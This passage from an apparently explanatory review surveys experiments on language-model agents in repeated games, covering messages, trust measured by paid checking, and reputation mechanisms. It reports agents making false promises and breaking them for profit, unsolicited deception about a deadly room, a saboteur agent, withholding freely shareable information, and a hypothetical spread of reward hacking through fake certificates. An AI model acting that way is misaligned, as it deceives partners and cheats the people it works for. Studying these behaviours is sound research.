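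With 25 possible strings, pairs with notebooks were right 87% of the time in the last 50 rounds, compared with 75% for pairs without them. Seeing more past rounds did not make up for the lack of a notebook. With 64 strings, pairs without notebooks were right 52% of the time whether they could see 20 past rounds or 40, while pairs with notebooks reached 94% with only ten.

With exactly eight strings, the notebooks made no difference, and pairs of both kinds averaged 54%. Some pairs did well, while others' scores stayed low for the rest of the game. Early mistakes were easier to fix when there were spare strings. With only eight, a sender that used the same string for two objects early on had one unused string left to repair the mistake, and the pair rarely found it.

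Notebooks also had a drawback when some senders later reused a string for a different object, because what the receiver had learned was then wrong. In another test, with 27 strings, the experimenters' software kept a table of the strings that had worked and showed it to both agents. These pairs were right 83% of the time, compared with 65% for pairs with private notebooks. Two companies' agents could use a similar public record without a person to maintain it.

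These comparisons come from one model and mostly from one to three runs per condition, so the exact percentages may not replicate. The sender and receiver also ran on the same model and shared a goal. Agents built on different models might find it harder to guess what the other has in mind.

### Conventions that do harm

A behavior could also spread among agents because it benefits them, even though it harms the people they work for. One candidate is **reward hacking**, which means earning a reward by exploiting how the work is scored instead of doing it properly.

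Suppose many purchasing agents trade on a platform where they can see one another's past deals, and one of them gets paid after submitting a fake inspection certificate. Agents use the public record to find honest partners, but they could also learn from it that fake certificates work. Even if the platform rejected the certificate, other agents might learn from the record how to attempt a better fake. Agents that learned to fake certificates might then fake other documents.

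Punishment by other agents may not stop an agent's habit of passing off bad work on its employer. In the Diplomacy experiments, the agents that punished a broken contract were the ones it had hurt. Other agents lose nothing when an employer gets bad work, so they don't have the same reason to object.

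## Experiments with language models that exchange free messages

An agent built on a language model can write "I'll cooperate next round", and another will understand it without the two first having to invent a code. The open questions are whether the first agent will keep its word and whether the second has good reason to believe it. Researchers have mostly tested this by letting agents write to each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and similar games.

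### Repairing trust after an accident

An agent can fail to cooperate by accident. If a software fault blocks Birch's payment for an inspection, Alder's agent sees only that the certificate is missing, and it may retaliate against a partner that meant to cooperate. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tested whether messages help agents recover from such accidents. The only model tested was Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and two copies of it played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent scored 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 5 and its partner scored 0. Every game lasted 30 rounds, but the agents knew only that each round had a 70% chance of being followed by another.

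A round had three steps:

1. Each agent read the record of past moves and its partner's latest message, reasoned in private and chose a move.
2. The software reversed each move with a probability of 10%. The agents knew that slips could happen, but they could not tell whether a partner's defection was one.
3. Each agent wrote one sentence, which its partner read before choosing its next move.

The control games left out the third step. The prompts also gave each agent one of three characters. Neutral agents tried to maximise their own payoff. Benevolent agents cared about their partner's payoff as much as their own and did not wish to deceive. Deceptive agents could consider misleading their partner if it served them. Each pairing played 15 games with messages and 15 without.

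After both sides had defected, neutral agents returned to cooperation with probability 0.22 when they could exchange messages and 0.09 when they couldn't. At those rates, an agent with messages would take four or five rounds on average to try cooperating again, and an agent without them would take 11. In one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to test its partner. Each agent then returned to cooperation just as the other retaliated, and both defected from round 20 until the end. In a game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it hoped both could cooperate from then on, and both did in round 18.

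Forgiving a partner because it promises to cooperate makes sense only if such promises are usually kept. Neutral agents broke 1.1% of their promises to cooperate, benevolent agents broke none, and deceptive agents broke 84%. The deceptive agents' prompt had invited them to mislead, so the 84% doesn't measure how often the model would lie without that invitation. The neutral agents' 1.1% is better evidence of that, because they had a selfish goal and no instruction to be honest. In this game, deceptive agents scored an average of 1.69 per round against neutral partners, less than the 2.33 that neutral agents averaged against each other.

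A program that searched the deceivers' private reasoning for telltale words did no better than chance at identifying the promises that the agent meant to break. A second program, which read the model's internal activity, separated these promises perfectly from those that the agent meant to keep. But it read that activity as the model stated its move, so it may have detected the move rather than the lie. The agent meant to keep only 25 of the 1,261 promises in this test.

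### A lie that partners can't punish

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also had four agents share a supply of apples. In each round, an agent could either harvest and split the apples equally with the other harvesters, or clean up waste and get nothing. Waste grew by 8 units a round and each cleaner removed 4, so two agents had to clean each round to stop it from building up. Too much waste shrank the harvest and eventually ended it. The table shows average payoffs per round when one of the four agents was deceptive.

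| The other three agents | Deceiver, with messages | Each of the others, with messages | Deceiver, without messages | Each of the others, without messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 7.13 | 1.38 | 3.76 | 2.14 |
| Neutral | 7.87 | 1.21 | 3.92 | 2.03 |

Messages nearly doubled the deceiver's payoff among benevolent agents, from 3.76 to 7.13. The deceiver had pledged to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested. The other agents cleaned 71–78% of the time with messages and 62–63% without, so the group earned more in total, but the deceiver's gain exceeded the group's, leaving the other agents with less combined.

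In the two-player game, an agent can punish a cheat by refusing to cooperate, which takes away the cheat's chance of earning 5 and affects nobody else. In the four-player game, an agent that stops cleaning reduces the harvest for everyone, including the honest agents. All four agents could see from a record who had harvested and who had cleaned, but they had no move that would hurt only the cheat. Similarly, Alder can stop paying for Birch's inspections, but if Alder and three other retailers pay for a public list of unsafe factories, Alder can't withhold the benefit from Birch alone. The retailers would need a way to shut Birch out of the list.

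Letting agents punish individuals doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four models from different developers play a ten-round game. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put in a shared pot. The software multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so a contributor got back only 0.4 of each token it put in. Agents could then spend a token to take three from another agent. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but average earnings fell from 184 tokens to 128. An agent that contributed nothing, and neither punished nor was punished, would have had at least 200. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute the fall in earnings to the exploitation and punishment of agents that signalled cooperation.

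When Madmoun and Lahlou multiplied the pot by 4 instead, messages raised contributions from 55% to 100%. They also ran this version with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and cooperation rose from 0% to 100%. But with four players and a multiplier of 4, contributors get back every token they put in. They lose nothing by contributing, so the game is no longer a social dilemma.

### One word or a course of lessons

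Free messages worked best in Madmoun and Lahlou's Stag Hunt. Four agents earned 10 each if they all hunted stag. If any hunted hare, the hare hunters got 3 and the stag hunters got nothing. Hunting stag therefore had the higher expected payoff only if each of the other three was more than about 67% likely to do the same. Groups of four different models never cooperated in silence, but they cooperated 96.7% of the time when each model could first send the group one word, which was usually "stag". In groups made up of two pairs of related models, messages raised cooperation from 52.2% to 100%.

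This result fits the theory. A hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by promising to hunt stag, and Aumann's objection doesn't apply.

Madmoun and Lahlou compared letting agents talk with teaching them through a series of games. The taught agents played a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a four-player version and a short game with a shared pot before the ten-round game with punishment. After each stage, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a short lesson about what had happened, and the software added it to the agents' next prompts. Agents that took the full course of games and lessons earned 153.6 tokens in the last game, 27.4% less than the 211.7 earned by agents that took none. Many of the taught agents cited the earlier lessons as a reason to expect betrayal. When vague advice replaced the lessons, agents that had played the same games earned 251.1 tokens, so the lessons,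 not the practice, lowered earnings.

Madmoun and Lahlou conclude that simple communication may be more reliable than training for coordination problems. But they tested the training course in a social dilemma, and the striking result for messages comes from a different game, the Stag Hunt. In that dilemma, with the pot multiplied by 1.6, messages cut earnings by 31%, slightly more than the full course did.

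### Steadier play

An erratic partner is hard to rely on even when it means no harm. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) measured how often agents changed their move from one round to the next. In the experiment, 19,200 pairs of agents, built on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, played ten rounds each. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, one much like Chicken, and Harmony, in which cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The prompts presented each game in six settings, such as business or international relations. In half of the pairs, the agents exchanged one sentence before each move.

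Messages reduced switching between moves from 63.8% to 18.9%. Agents choosing at random would switch only half the time. Without messages, 92% of Qwen agents and 83% of Granite agents changed their move in every round, and many did so even in Harmony, where there was never a reason to stop cooperating. Lorè and colleagues suspect that these models tend to avoid repeating their last output. Switching fell much less in Gemma (14.5 percentage points) and Falcon (8.3), so much of the overall drop came from two small models, Qwen and Granite, alternating less. Across the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, messages made play significantly steadier in 71 and less steady in five, all of them in social or team settings.

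Steady play doesn't show that trust is justified, because an agent that always defects never changes its move either. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, messages raised mutual cooperation from 42% to 72% of rounds. When an agent cooperated, its partner also cooperated 88% of the time with messages, compared with 72% without them, so cooperating became less risky. But the same figures would appear if both agents had become more inclined to cooperate without judging whether the other's message was credible.

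Lorè and colleagues tested the effect of the messages by replacing them with unrelated sentences, such as "The sky is blue", and measuring how likely the model was to switch. In Falcon, these sentences reduced switching about as much as the partner's real message did. In Qwen, the real message reduced it by 12.9 points and the unrelated text by 7.4. The latest message made little difference by itself in Gemma and Granite. In a further test, all four models' reactions to the same message depended on what the partner had just done. Testing whether the models' trust was justified would also require partners that lie.

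### False promises without a prompt to lie

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, tested 18 models without instructing them to deceive. The main game was Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The model chose first and then wrote to its opponent, who had not yet chosen. The comparison versions included one in which every payoff was zero and another in which the opponent had already chosen, so a lie could not influence that choice. Each model played each version 144 times.

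Eleven of the 18 models misstated their choice more often when lying could raise their payoff than when all payoffs were zero, although this effect remained significant in only four after a correction for multiple comparisons. Eleven models also misstated their choice more often when the message could still influence the opponent. In a Stag Hunt, the models claimed to choose the risky cooperative move but chose the safe one in 244 trials, and did the reverse in 66. Aumann's objection concerns this kind of false promise. Adding "Remember that lying is morally wrong" significantly reduced deception in eight models. GPT-4 Turbo stopped lying, while Llama 3 still lied fairly often.

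In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six one-off group games. The models departed from their announced moves in 56.6% of cases. In games with two possible moves, they departed in more than 70% of the cases where they could profit from it. The models mostly did not acknowledge in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. However, Shi and colleagues had assigned the announcements, so the models had not chosen the promises they broke. Some departures were also harmless, such as when an agent took on a necessary task after announcing that it would not.

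In a second set of experiments, the agents wrote their own announcements. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. Each agent made a private plan, announced a move to the group and then chose its actual move. GPT-5.2 broke between 15% and 97% of its promises, depending on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 broke between 0% and 62%, and Llama 4 Maverick between 10% and 99%. Because the rates varied so much between games, a single "honesty score" for a model would poorly predict its behavior in a new situation. In the games with the most broken promises, more than 90% of the breaches already appeared in the agents' private plans.

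The number of broken promises is also a poor measure of harm. In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. Each gains by ordering the expensive dish, but all do better if everyone orders the cheap one. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents and groups of Llama agents both broke more than 96% of their promises in this game. The GPT agents ended up ordering the expensive dish and earned 2.00 each. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99.

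Llama did poorly when mixed with Claude. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. When the Claude agents announced that they would order the cheap dish, Llama tended to order it, but they then ordered the expensive one. The earnings gap lasted all ten rounds. Llama did slightly worse when it spoke last, after hearing every other agent's announcement.

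When Claude and GPT agents played together, nearly all of them falsely promised in the first round to order the cheap dish. By the fourth, they were all truthfully announcing the expensive one. As their announcements became truthful, their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, but they still weren't cooperating and earned 2.00 each throughout.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

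A purchasing agent might refuse to help a partner even when helping is free. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model 20 rounds to complete tasks that required information held by other agents. Agents could send information at no cost and without losing it themselves. Each was prompted to maximise the group's total revenue. Agents that always asked for what they needed, always shared and submitted their work promptly would complete about 204 tasks.

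To tell whether agents were unwilling or unable to cooperate, Yadav and colleagues had software handle one side of the exchange at a time. When the software made all the requests, a low score meant that agents weren't sharing. When it answered all the requests, a low score meant that agents weren't asking for the right things or submitting finished work. The table shows what share of 204 tasks some of the models completed.

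| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Sharing automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

The o3 agents could do the work but held back information. They treated it as something to trade, and one described an item as "a great bargaining chip", though the game did not require bargaining. A bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece shared nearly tripled o3's output, and explicit instructions to request, share and submit raised it by 83%. The sharing bonus did much less for GPT-4.1-mini, which often failed to submit finished tasks, so it would help Alder to find out which problem a partner has before trying to fix it.

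### Slow reactions

Retaliation deters cheating less when it comes late. Suppose that after each inspection bargain, Alder and Birch make another with probability *d*, and Alder's agent responds to cheating only after *k* rounds. By cheating, Birch's agent gains 1 unit in each of those rounds and loses 1 in every later round. Cheating is worthwhile if *d*<sup>*k*</sup> is below 1/2. With *d* = 0.8, the longest delay that still deters cheating is three rounds, since 0.8³ is 0.512 and 0.8⁴ is about 0.41.

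*Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) tested how delay affects cooperation in GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Two copies of a model played a Prisoner's Dilemma for 60 seconds and could change their moves every second, but each change took effect after a fixed delay. The agents sent no free messages, so the delay affected only how soon each saw what the other had done. The prompt mentioned the delay but did not suggest exploiting it.

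Mutual cooperation was most common with no delay, least common with a delay of 5 or 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 or 20 seconds. In one game with a 5-second delay, an agent mistook its partner's lack of retaliation for patience and defected again. The calculation above predicts the fall in cooperation but not the recovery. Nishimoto and colleagues explain that the agents mostly copied each other's last move and soon went back to cooperating, so chains of retaliation had less time to build up when delays were long. They reproduced the pattern with a simple program that usually played tit-for-tat and was otherwise more likely to defect the longer the delay. They ran only ten games at each delay, and a 60-second game leaves little time for reactions that take 20 seconds, so the recovery might disappear in longer games.

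### Habit or strategy?

One possible reason free messages help in social dilemmas is that language models have learned habits from human text, in which people who say "let's cooperate" usually do. The agents may also be using messages strategically because they expect to meet again. If habit is responsible, messages should also work in a one-off game or a known last round. Strategic agents should keep their promises only when future cooperation is worth more to them than cheating now.

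Theory allows for useful talk in some of these experiments. In Tirapongprasert and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, as in the repeated inspection bargain, cooperating can be the better choice even for an agent that doubts its partner. Ignoring accidental slips, a 27% chance that the partner will cooperate until cheated is enough, and a message could plausibly raise an agent's confidence above that level. The neutral agents' near-perfect honesty could therefore be strategic, or it could reflect a habit of doing what they said they would do.

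Broken promises are better evidence of strategy. The models in Taylor and Bergen's experiment lied more when they could gain by it, and those in Shi and colleagues' one-off games usually broke promises when they could profit from it. When Shi and colleagues had models play a game with a shared pot repeatedly, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 broke 97–100% of their promises in the first round, but 10% or fewer by the last few rounds. The agents may not have expected a second round when they made their first choice. They may also have learned from the results that lying didn't benefit them, without planning for later rounds.

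*When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test, because the same models played both one-off games and games with a known length of ten rounds. Pairs of agents, prompted to be cooperative or selfish, played 26,880 games. They exchanged ordinary language, numbers or nothing. In some games, the agents or the software produced random numbers instead of messages.

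In the one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, ordinary language made pairs of selfish GPT-4o agents more cooperative. There were no later rounds to influence, so strategy can't explain the increase. Selfish Claude Haiku 4.5 agents did the opposite, cooperating 2% of the time with language and 53% when they exchanged decimal numbers. Selfish DeepSeek-V3 agents cooperated 33% of the time with language and more than 54% with any kind of number. In the last round of the repeated game, where a selfish agent should always defect, DeepSeek-V3 agents cooperated at least 88% of the time with numbers, but only 18% with language.

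Models that cooperate in a known last round seem to act from habit, but a single habit of keeping one's word can't explain why language had opposite effects on different models. Human text is a large part of every model's training, so differences in later training may matter more. Taylor and Bergen also suspect that training matters more than size, because deception did not consistently rise or fall with size within a model family. Other results suggest habits that have little to do with promises, such as o3's bargaining over free information and Falcon's steadier play after reading about the sky.

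On balance, habit better explains why messages change behavior when agents have nothing to gain later, and strategy better explains when agents break their promises. To separate the two, researchers could give the same models the same messages and vary the chance of another round. They would also need to vary whether a partner had kept past promises, because an agent that relies on habit might believe a known liar.

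The results on repair and steadier play come from small models. Stronger models may need less help from messages, for example if they already play without alternating between moves. The evidence on false promises includes more capable models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, though these are no longer the newest. Taylor and Bergen found that models with better scores on two reasoning tests adjusted their lying more according to whether it could benefit them, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.53 when they used the zero-payoff game for comparison. Yadav and colleagues found almost no relationship between general ability and how much a group of agents achieved. Stronger models may therefore be better at recognising when a false promise would benefit them, but no more or less willing to help.

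## Experiments that measure trust by what agents pay to check one another

Alder could measure how much its agent trusts Birch's by asking the agent or by counting how often the agent pays for its own inspection instead of relying on Birch's report, but the two methods can give opposite results.

### Asking an agent whether it trusts

Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, tried to make one copy of a model trust another. They used 24 variations on small talk, prewritten friendly conversations and prompts that described an existing relationship. They then measured trust in three ways:

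- **A questionnaire** of 18 questions, which psychologists designed for people in close relationships.
- **Investment games**, in which the first copy could typically hand over part of $10, $1,000 or $100,000. The money would grow, and the second copy would decide how much to return.
- **Persuasion**, or how often the first copy changed its answer to a question after reading the second copy's counterargument, which was the same in every variation.

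Small talk raised the questionnaire's scores for "faith" in the partner by 6.5–14.8 percentage points, and persuasion on contentious questions raised them by 15.5–18.1 points. But in seven of its eight versions, it lowered investment from the $1,000 budget. Across all 24 variations, the correlation between faith and investment at $1,000 was −0.54. Most other correlations between questionnaire scores and investments were weaker, so a high score doesn't reliably predict low investment either.

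None of the variations gave the first copy any evidence of how the second behaves, so any trust they produced was unjustified. The models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3) are also old now.

Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, found a similar mismatch in eight models they tested in 2024. All eight rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. When the models saw ten predictions from a human expert and ten from an algorithm and had to bet on one of the two, they chose the algorithm more often, although the human was the better predictor in half of the trials.

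A model's self-reports can still be informative. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models what they intended to do in a specific task, then gave them the task in the same conversation. In three of the four tasks, the answers predicted behavior about as well as people's stated intentions do, with an average correlation of 0.40. Broad personality questions predicted almost nothing. When the task came in a new conversation, the answers no longer predicted some behaviors, such as giving in to others' opinions. Alder's agent might therefore describe its trust accurately during a test and act differently in a deal the next week.

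### What a skipped check reveals

Suppose an inspection costs Alder $100 and a leaky batch of tents would cost it $2,000. If Birch's report has a probability *q* of being false, relying on it costs Alder an average of $2,000*q*. Skipping the inspection is better only if *q* is below 5%, so an agent that skips it is betting Alder's money that the report is at least 95% likely to be true.

An agent's willingness to risk skipping a check is better evidence of trust than a questionnaire, but a single skipped check could also come from carelessness, and an agent that checks everything may just be cautious. An experimenter therefore has to know how often the agent would check a stranger.

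### An escape room

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, built a game around this idea. Four agents try to escape from a room by giving a four-part password. Each agent knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, which is one part of the password. For the other puzzles, it sees which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer. Agents A, B and C are copies of the model under test. Agent D is a program that Chen set to be right or wrong in each game.

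Every agent starts with four coins and chooses one action per round:

- **Check** a puzzle, which costs one coin and lets the agent solve it privately.
- **Volunteer** a password. If it is right, all surviving agents escape. If it is wrong, the volunteer dies.
- **Pass**.

If nobody volunteers, a randomly chosen agent dies. Agents that escape score their remaining coins, and the others score nothing. Nobody tells the agents when D is wrong, so they have to infer it from a volunteer's death or from a second agent getting a different answer to D's puzzle.

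Chen also had copies of each model play with no memory of earlier games, using the same prompt but without the running summary that the other copies carried from game to game. How often these copies check shows how cautious the model is with strangers. Chen measures trust by how far the model's rate of checking falls below this baseline once it can remember a reliable partner. The table gives the three copies' total checks per game.

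| Model | No memory | Memory, D always right | Memory, D wrong in first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

Four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60–85% when D was always right. GPT-5.4-mini cut it less, from an already low level, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed.

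GPT-5.1 checked nearly three times as often when D had made one early mistake, although checks cost the same, so D's record clearly affected its checking. A model with a memory might also check less because it has learned that checks waste coins, whoever its partner is, but that would not explain this difference. The totals still measure trust in the whole team more than trust in D. Even without memory, at most about a quarter of any model's checks were on D's puzzle, and only 7% of GPT-5.1's were, so most of the checks that the models dropped were on copies of themselves.

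### After a mistake

When D was wrong in the first game and right in the next ten, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on D. GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D, compared with 7% without memory. Opus and Sonnet rechecked the whole team, and about 25% of Opus's checks went to D with or without memory.

GPT-5.1 and Opus differed less than these shares suggest. When D never failed, only 12% of Opus's checks went to D, so the early mistake doubled D's share. Multiplying the averages shows that both models checked D about once every two games after the mistake. They differed mainly in how often they checked the other agents, about 1.6 times per game for Opus and 0.6 for GPT-5.1.

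Because a mistake in the first game comes before any trust has formed, Chen also had D play three games correctly and then fail twice. Opus made 2.51 checks per game in this version, compared with 1.33 when D never failed.

Agents began checking D less often again as it kept giving right answers, but by the end of the 11 games most models still checked D more often than they checked a partner with a clean record. These agents had to rely on D's record alone, whereas the agents in Tirapongprasert and colleagues' experiment could also repair trust with a message.

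Two failures in a row drew a larger share of checks to an agent than two failures spread apart. When D failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D. When D failed in games 1 and 5, the share was 24%, about the same as after a single failure, even though the second failure was more recent. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks was almost the same in both cases, so the timing affected how the models distributed their checks more than how many they made.

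Chen suggests that when D fails twice in a row, an agent's running summary simply records that D is unreliable. The agents may also have missed the later failure, or not traced it to D, because they were less vigilant by then.

### Why constant checking lost

GPT-5.1 kept the most coins in every version of the game, and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept the fewest. In the versions where D sometimes failed, GPT-5.1's agents kept an average of 2.9 coins and 84% survived, while Flash's agents kept 0.9 coins and 44% survived. Of the deaths among Flash's agents, 99% happened because nobody volunteered.

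Flash's agents spent about 1.9 coins each on checks, compared with 0.6 for GPT-5.1's. If Flash's agents had still spent that much but survived as often as GPT-5.1's, they would have kept about 1.8 coins each. Flash's extra deaths therefore account for a little under half of the gap in coins kept, and its extra spending on checks accounts for the rest.

Flash's caution protected it from wrong passwords, which killed fewer than 1% of its agents and about 5% of GPT-5.1's. If waiting had carried no penalty and one wrong password had killed the whole team, Flash's policy might have won. Alder's situation is closer to that game when it has months to choose a supplier and a bad batch of tents could ruin it. Flash's hesitation may also not have come from distrust, since a weaker model could both check too much and be slow to commit.

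The order of the models between these two depended on the conditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept more coins than Sonnet when D was reliable (3.79 versus 3.08) but fewer when D failed in games 1 and 5 (1.86 versus 2.70).

Chen ran only five series of games per model with a reliable D and ten with each pattern of failures, so the rankings in the middle are uncertain. The puzzles were also simple arithmetic, and D followed a fixed script.

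### How much checking is right

Chen's measure shows whether an agent checks less, but not whether it checks the right amount. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, wrote 324 scenarios in which they could calculate the best choice. In each, a model made three decisions about an imperfect partner, such as whether to delegate a job, test the partner's work or help it improve. The rules included every cost and probability the model needed.

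GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 97% of the scenarios. The other six models, five of them newer than Chen's models, often paid for tests they didn't need. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of 32 scenarios where the best first step was to skip testing. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that lowered their expected loss by only 0.046. More than half of the unnecessary tests would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have improved a later decision.

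Sonnet 5 also passed up chances to learn about its partner by working with it. In 14 of 15 scenarios, it took the cheaper first step, even though a slightly more expensive one would have revealed enough about the partner to save money later. Yet it bought the information every time when a similar scenario offered it as an audit, so an agent can check a lot and still learn little about its partner.

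### When trust spreads

*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) also defines trust as reduced checking. It argues against measuring trust by cooperation, because an agent can cooperate while checking its partner's every move. The paper models a population of 100 agents that play repeated games and tend to copy whoever earns more.

A trusting agent in this model starts with tit-for-tat and pays each round to find out what its partner did. After enough cooperation (three rounds in the main version), it cooperates every round and checks its partner's move only 25% of the time. If a check reveals a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat permanently.

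Suppose mutual cooperation earns each agent 1 per round, a check costs 0.25, and the game lasts 50 rounds. Two ordinary tit-for-tat players earn 37.5 each, because they check every round. Two trusting agents earn about 46.3 each.

The model also includes an exploiter that cooperates until its partner trusts it and then always defects. On average, it makes about four undetected defections before a trusting partner's check catches it. Even with the model's largest gain from defecting, 2 per round, the exploiter ends up with about 10, far less than it would have earned by continuing to cooperate.

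How far trust spreads, and whether it helps, depends on the game:

- **In the Prisoner's Dilemma**, trusting agents were the most common type when checks had an intermediate cost. Very expensive checks favoured agents that always defect. Adding trusting agents and exploiters to the population raised cooperation at every cost that Perret and colleagues studied.
- **In the Stag Hunt**, trusting agents were common but didn't raise cooperation, because agents that always cooperate did well without paying for any checks.
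- **When agents sometimes defected by accident**, trust raised cooperation in both games. A trusting agent misses some of its partner's slips and so doesn't retaliate, whereas tit-for-tat answers each one.

*When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020) models the Prisoner's Dilemma and finds that trusting strategies do best when the interaction is moderately important and lasts many rounds.

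In Perret and colleagues' model, a trusting agent never forgives, whereas most of Chen's models partly forgave. The exploiter defects as soon as its partner trusts it, and the stakes never change, so the model leaves out agents that wait before cheating, like the one in the Diplomacy experiments.

### Partners that gain from being trusted

In Chen's experiment, D had no motive to deceive the others, and its answers didn't depend on whether they checked them. The experiment therefore shows how models respond to a partner's reliability. If a partner can gain by cheating, checks also deter cheating, so a low rate of checking is harder to interpret.

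Suppose Birch's agent gains 6 by faking a report and loses a deposit of 24 if Alder's agent catches it. Faking is profitable only if Alder's agent checks fewer than one report in four. If Alder's agent checks one in three, Birch's agent stays honest and every check finds a genuine report. By Chen's measure, Alder's agent would look slow to trust a partner with a perfect record, but if it stopped checking, Birch's agent would start to cheat.

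Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026), in *Four Bridges*, studied agents that did have a motive to deceive. Four agents chose among three rooms with food and one deadly room, and food was worth more to an agent that didn't have to share it. Only one agent knew which room was deadly. That agent misled the others or withheld what it knew in 73% of runs, without being instructed to deceive.

When the warning was honest, agents that questioned it entered the deadly room more often (44%) than those that did not (21%). The uninformed agents had no way to check the warning and, in this version, didn't know that any agent had inside information. When Casey and colleagues told all the agents that one of them did, the share of honest runs in which at least one uninformed agent entered the deadly room fell from 88% to 0.4%. Most models also became more honest, although the number of runs with outright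 lies rose from 1 to 42, mainly because informed agents denied knowing anything.

Agents may also identify an untrustworthy partner but make little use of that knowledge. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated 20 deals in a row, and one of them had a secret goal of making every deal fail. By the fifth deal, the honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest trust score in 82.5–100% of assessments. The scores alone didn't significantly increase the number of agreements. When the prompt also explained how to use them, the agreement rate for agents built on Grok 4.1 Fast was up to 23 percentage points higher than without scores, while agents built on Gemini 2.5 Flash gained less.

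Sarker and colleagues let agents see every vote for free, and Casey and colleagues gave agents no way to buy a check, so neither experiment tested paid checking between opponents. Researchers could test it by replacing D in Chen's game with an agent that earns coins whenever the others accept a wrong answer. GPT-5.1 won Chen's game by hardly ever checking a partner that had proven reliable, but that habit could make it the easiest model for such an opponent to exploit.

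## Experiments comparing reputation, contracts, mediators and similarity signals

Alder's agent would need fewer checks if Birch's agent had nothing to gain by cheating. The operator of the platform where agents meet can sometimes arrange this by changing the rules of the game. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four such changes, using the same models and games throughout.

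The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and Gemini 3 Flash, which entered twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without. The prompts told each agent to maximise its own points, and the agents exchanged no free messages. They made more than 50,000 decisions, nearly all in four social dilemmas:

- **The Prisoner's Dilemma** had the same payoffs as the inspection bargain.
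- **In the public goods game**, each of three players could put 1 unit into a pot. The software multiplied the pot by 1.5 and split it equally, so a contributor got back only half of its own unit.
- **In the Traveler's Dilemma**, two sellers each named a price from 2 to 5. If the prices matched, both earned that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earned its price plus 2, and the other earned the lower price minus 2. Both do well at 5, but each gains by undercutting the other, until both are at 2.
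- **In the trust game**, an investor decided whether to hand over more money while a partner decided, without seeing that choice, whether to share the returns.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

**Repetition** keeps the same partners together. Each round had a 0.8 probability of leading to another, and agents could see the last three rounds. Suppose each agent cooperates unless it sees a defection in those rounds. An agent that defects gains 1 immediately, then loses 1 in each of at least the next three rounds if play continues. Its expected loss is at least 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about 1.95, so it does better by cooperating.

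Under **reputation**, each agent gets a random partner every round and sees a record of what that partner did before. The threat of punishment is the same, but other agents carry it out. One workable rule is to treat every agent as good until it defects against a good partner, and to cooperate only with good agents. To apply this rule, Alder's agent must know whether Birch's last defection was a betrayal or a deserved punishment, which depends on how Birch's partner had behaved earlier. Tewolde and colleagues therefore tested a short record, which covered only the partner's own games, and a long one, which also covered the history of its former partners.

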